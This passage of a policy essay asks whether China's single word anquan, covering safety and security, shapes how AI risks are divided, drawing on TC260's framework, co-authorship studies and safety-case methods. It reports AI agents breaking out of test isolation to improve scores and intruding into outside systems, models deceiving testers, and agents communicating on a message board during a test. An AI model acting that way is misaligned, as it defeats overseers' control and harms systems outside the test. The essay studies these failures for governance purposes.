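The causal part of the argument comes from Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a book about classification systems. Once a classification enters an organisation's routines, it affects what people there see, ignore and record. Zhao expects an overloaded word to end up in requirement templates and database fields, where a good explanation at one meeting won't correct it. In the automated vehicle example, reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may ask for a better list of hazards but never for a threat model.

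Zhao answers three objections:

- **The old usage is too well established.** Zhao considers this the strongest objection, since *anquan* is in the names of laws, standards and professional qualifications. The proposal therefore keeps every official name and asks authors to add the new term in papers, textbooks and project documents. Zhao also turns the objection round, because a confusing word does more damage once it is built into forms.
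- ***Anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term.** Neither did "firewall", "sandbox" or "cloud" at first.
- **Safety and security are intertwined, so there is no point in separating them.** Causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine too, and doctors still need a word for each.

The third reply is the most persuasive. An engineer can't easily explain how a security flaw defeats a safety claim if the same word means both "security" and "safety". But Zhao's evidence that the shared word does harm is an imagined review, not a record of real reviewers who missed something. Zhao accepts that *anbao* will disappear if it doesn't make communication easier.

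Bowker and Star's point also applies to languages with separate words for safety and security. A form with a box for each can hide a problem that belongs in both. English has both words, yet when OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, the part about its model still went to the wrong people.

### What TC260 puts under one heading

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. It released the third edition of its AI framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the country's cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency Xinhua's website. The Chinese title uses *anquan*, and the official English title uses "safety".

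TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers a wide range of problems. One short list of risks from models includes false statements, malicious instructions planted in a model's input, and models that bypass protections or deceive their testers. A box beside it describes models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and intruded into real systems outside. The box names no company, but it fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did.

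Another entry covers robots that misread their surroundings. It lists deliberately deceptive images and false signals alongside blocked views and sudden changes of light. A stop sign half covered by mud and one half covered by a prankster's stickers would both belong in this entry, but NSF and DARPA funded work on the two cases separately.

TC260 also covers bias, unlike Britain's renamed institute. A separate TC260 document sets out nine "ethical safety" principles, including fairness and human control, according to *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Having "cybersecurity" in its name evidently hasn't limited the committee to defending against intruders.

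TC260 has taken some steps towards getting people to work on risks together, which is harder than putting the risks on one list. In spring 2026 the cybersecurity committee set up a working group on AI, known as WG9, with 89 member organisations. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that WG9's chairman is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. By comparison, the international committees for AI and for security had only temporary groups to connect them.

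WG9 is working on two mandatory standards. One is for AI agents and covers permissions, tool use, human intervention in high-risk operations, and emergency shutdown. If such a standard applied to the payment agent, the manager's approval might have to work against both a fraudster and an agent trying to finish its task quickly. Some participants object that "intelligent agent" still has no clear definition and that binding rules are premature.

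The other standard is for AI services that imitate people, and the drafting group's leaders expect it to be approved in April 2027. Its drafters have debated excessive reliance on AI and the protection of children. These issues are close to the problem of the widower and his companion chatbot, which came nearest to being an unowned risk among the cases compared earlier. In China, a cybersecurity committee is writing a compulsory standard for that problem.

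A broad word may have helped here, but the regulator's existing plans could also explain the standard. The regulator had already drafted rules for such services in December 2025, and the standard was meant to accompany them. California also passed a law on companion chatbots without combining safety and security into one word, so a government that wants to regulate these products can evidently do so in either language.

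### Joint work or confusion?

The work is divided even within TC260. WG9 is writing its standard for agents, while the data security group is proposing a separate one on how agents process data. China's industry ministry also has its own AI standards committee, with eight working groups, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*.

Chinese car standards have the same divisions as the international ones, although all those that Zhao lists have *anquan* in their names. This counts against the idea that having one word produces one profession, but it isn't a clean test, because some of these standards correspond to ISO's and China may have imported the division along with the text.

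In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, Wang Zhiwei of the Chinese regulator's data and technology centre also says that governance across fields needs strengthening where AI overlaps with data security and personal information. Both of those fields already fall under *anquan* or close to it.

Most of the recorded confusion is in English. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closes consultation on draft “Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)”* calls the same draft a "Safety" system in its heading and a "Security" system in the text. SESEC's report on the standards week uses "AI Safety" in its headline and "AI security" throughout the text. The translated title of the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) uses both "Cybersecurity" and "Basic Safety Requirements" for generative AI, while the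 Chinese title uses *anquan* in both places. These examples show that translators have a problem, but they don't show that Chinese engineers misunderstand one another.

A more serious confusion is about what makes a model safe. According to the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), standards that took effect in November 2025 require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions and to update the questions at least monthly. They cover 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". When the China Media Project asked Zhipu's model about Taiwan's democratisation, the model answered that there was no such process. A Chinese tester could record that answer as a success for *anquan*, while a foreign researcher would probably call it censorship.

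This matters when countries negotiate. In December 2024, large Chinese AI companies signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security". Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, thought it closely resembled foreign companies' thinking about catastrophic risk. The China Media Project replied that 10 of the 17 signatories had contributed to the standards with the political questions. Both can be right, because a company can worry about losing control of a model and also censor it.

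*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) acknowledges that *anquan* often blurs extreme risks with cybersecurity and political content. It also describes how the second edition of TC260's framework gave more attention to weapons and loss of human control. The broad word may have made these subjects easier to add, because nobody had to argue that they belonged with a cybersecurity committee.

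Politics explains much of the same evidence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the internet regulator has become cautious about new binding laws and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. A regulator in that position has reason to make its list of risks long. The third edition lists foreign export controls as a threat to the supply of chips and software. A safety engineer or a penetration tester would be unlikely to add that entry without some political encouragement.

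The Chinese comparison therefore modestly supports the idea that the words cause the gaps. A single word seems to go with a single list of risks, but specialists still divide the work, and the regulator's interests, rather than the word, could explain the list.

### Who writes papers with whom?

Another way to look for separate communities is to count who works together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller did this for AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers, about 45% purely on safety, 46% purely on ethics and the rest mixed.

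They then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection, and found that 83.1% of the ties were between people in the same group. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

Assuming there are only two groups, the overall figure is higher than both of the others because a tie between the groups counts against both groups' figures but only once in the total. For every 100 ties between the groups, the percentages imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics, so the overall share is 491 out of 591, or 83.1%. If topic made no difference to people's choice of co-authors, the share would be about half.

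This calculation allows only two groups, yet 51% of the authors in the network had work that matched both lists of terms. Roytburg and Miller apparently either left these people out of the 83.1% or assigned each of them to one side. In the first case, the figure excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller's abstract misstates their best-known result by attributing more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics fields to 5% of *papers* rather than 5% of *authors*. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, and the best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of these paths. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect most of this network whatever the labels, so we can learn little from the result about a division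 between safety and ethics.

A different measure gives better evidence of a division. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The division is real, but smaller than a reader might infer from the 83.1% figure.

The study can't measure how often safety researchers work with security researchers. Roytburg and Miller treat AI security as a field related to safety that adapts its concerns to present-day systems, and they include a conference on secure machine learning among their specialist venues. If an alignment researcher writes a paper with someone whose job is attacking models, their count could treat this as a tie within safety.

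Roytburg and Miller published their code and filtered data, so somebody could use them to build a better study, mainly by sorting the safety papers into alignment, accidents and attacks. It would also need papers from the large security conferences, where many specialists in attacks publish. The closest measurement discussed so far is the review of red-teaming papers that Sinha and colleagues used. That review is strong evidence of separate subjects, but it doesn't show whether the authors know one another.

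Even a perfect count of co-authors wouldn't show what causes the gaps. Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, funding and university departments, and consider the barriers more social and institutional than intellectual. If they are right, incentives matter more than words, and joint grants would do more to close the gaps than shared definitions.

### Crossing the boundary without new definitions

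Some people already work across the division, although the vocabulary is unsettled. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) write about warning signs of loss of control, a concern that came from the safety community, although two of them work on AI security policy. In the other direction, Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, lists a post on its *Global Policy* page called "Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk", which uses a security term for the laboratory's main subject.

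*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which looks to other safety-critical industries for methods, includes an ordinary security failure if it could plausibly make people less able to check, stop or reverse what an AI is doing. A stolen laptop would usually be out of scope, but a stolen password for the shutdown system would be in scope. This practical rule depends on what the failure could lead to, so nobody has to decide first whether it is a safety failure.

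### Would stricter definitions help?

Lin and colleagues expect that clearly distinguishing accidents from attacks will help researchers choose methods, funders allocate money and governments write rules. They offer these benefits as reasons to adopt their definitions, without results from people who have used them. Open Philanthropy drew a similar distinction, based on intent, in its 2025 call to explain which kind of work it preferred. This made the call clearer but didn't bring the two groups together.

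Nuclear power is a useful precedent because people in the field have long distinguished accidents from malicious acts. According to Qi and colleagues, negotiators and treaties dealt with safety and security separately, and rules on sharing information also developed separately. Clear definitions weren't enough to close the gap, since in 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency was still suggesting that the two communities would benefit from working together more.

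Cars are a better argument for new words. ISO named the problem of the pedestrian behind the umbrella, and engineers now have a standard for it. But ISO also supplied a method and a committee to maintain it. Engineers could not have learned from a glossary entry alone how to prevent the accident.

### Would a shared framework help?

Qi and colleagues have a more modest aim than Lin and colleagues. They want people who disagree about definitions to consider both kinds of risk anyway, and they offer a framework for comparing the two. This avoids a long argument over words, but nobody is obliged to use the framework.

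TC260's framework isn't binding either, but it has a standards committee behind it. Sheehan and Singer report that four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. This work is the clearest evidence that a shared framework can change what people write. It is harder to tell from outside whether the framework has prevented any accidents, and CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* notes that China's standards body has recently become less transparent.

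### Separate teams with fixed points of exchange

Zhao explains that in 2018 Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly proposed keeping safety and security assurance largely separate but synchronised. Each team would use its own methods, but the teams would have to exchange particular information. Johnson and Kelly thought joint assurance was difficult partly because the two professions differ in their processes, information, language and philosophy.

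A hypothetical drug pump shows why the timing matters. Its safety tests take six weeks, and its security team issues a software update every four. If every update needs the full tests, the pump will never run software that has finished them, but if none does, an update could change the dose without anyone noticing. The teams could agree that updates that affect the dose calculation wait for full testing and others get a shorter check. To do this, the safety team has to tell the security team which parts of the software can hurt a patient.

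This approach fits what is known about training, because it doesn't expect a security engineer to become a safety engineer, and it leaves both professions' standards in place. But there is little evidence of its use in practice. Zhao presents Johnson and Kelly's framework as a well-reasoned proposal and gives no results from companies that have tried it. OpenAI's plan to send alerts to researchers as well as security engineers is broadly similar, but too new to judge.

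### Safety cases that have to consider attack

Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud set out a method called "security-informed safety" in 2013. It starts from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe. Reviewers ask how an attack could undermine each part of that argument. For the drug pump, they might accept the evidence that the dose calculation is correct and then ask who could alter the patient's recorded weight.

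This remedy has the best official backing of the four. According to Zhao, Britain's National Protective Security Authority advises that a safety case is incomplete if it ignores security. The draft of the next IEC 61508 also requires consideration of malicious action. Official guidance is evidence that institutions accept an idea, but it doesn't show how well engineers carry it out.

The method mainly addresses how attacks could compromise safety, so it offers little to a hospital worried about somebody copying its records. Zhao cites a systematic review that found researchers have concentrated on how security affects safety and still lack explicit models of how each affects the other. For AI, reviewers would also have to treat the model as a possible attacker, which was unnecessary in the original method.

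OpenAI's handling of the agents' message board on 27 June 2026 is a practical test of all four remedies. The last column below is a judgement about what each remedy could have changed.

| Remedy | Evidence of use | Could it have helped on 27 June? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter definitions | Funders and car standards use similar distinctions | Probably not, because a correct label wouldn't have told the responders whom to call |
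| Shared framework | TC260's has led to standards | Perhaps, if staff had used it to plan the test |
| Separate teams with fixed exchanges | A published proposal, with OpenAI planning something similar | Yes, if contact between agents was on the list of things to report |
| Security-informed safety case | British guidance, and a related requirement in the draft of IEC 61508 | Yes, if the case relied on the agents being unable to communicate |

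A company could combine the last two. Its safety case would state that the agents can't communicate, and the exchange rules would name the person to call if anyone saw them communicating. An on-call engineer could then act on the message board without deciding whether it was a safety or security problem. The company would still have to give that person the authority to stop the test.
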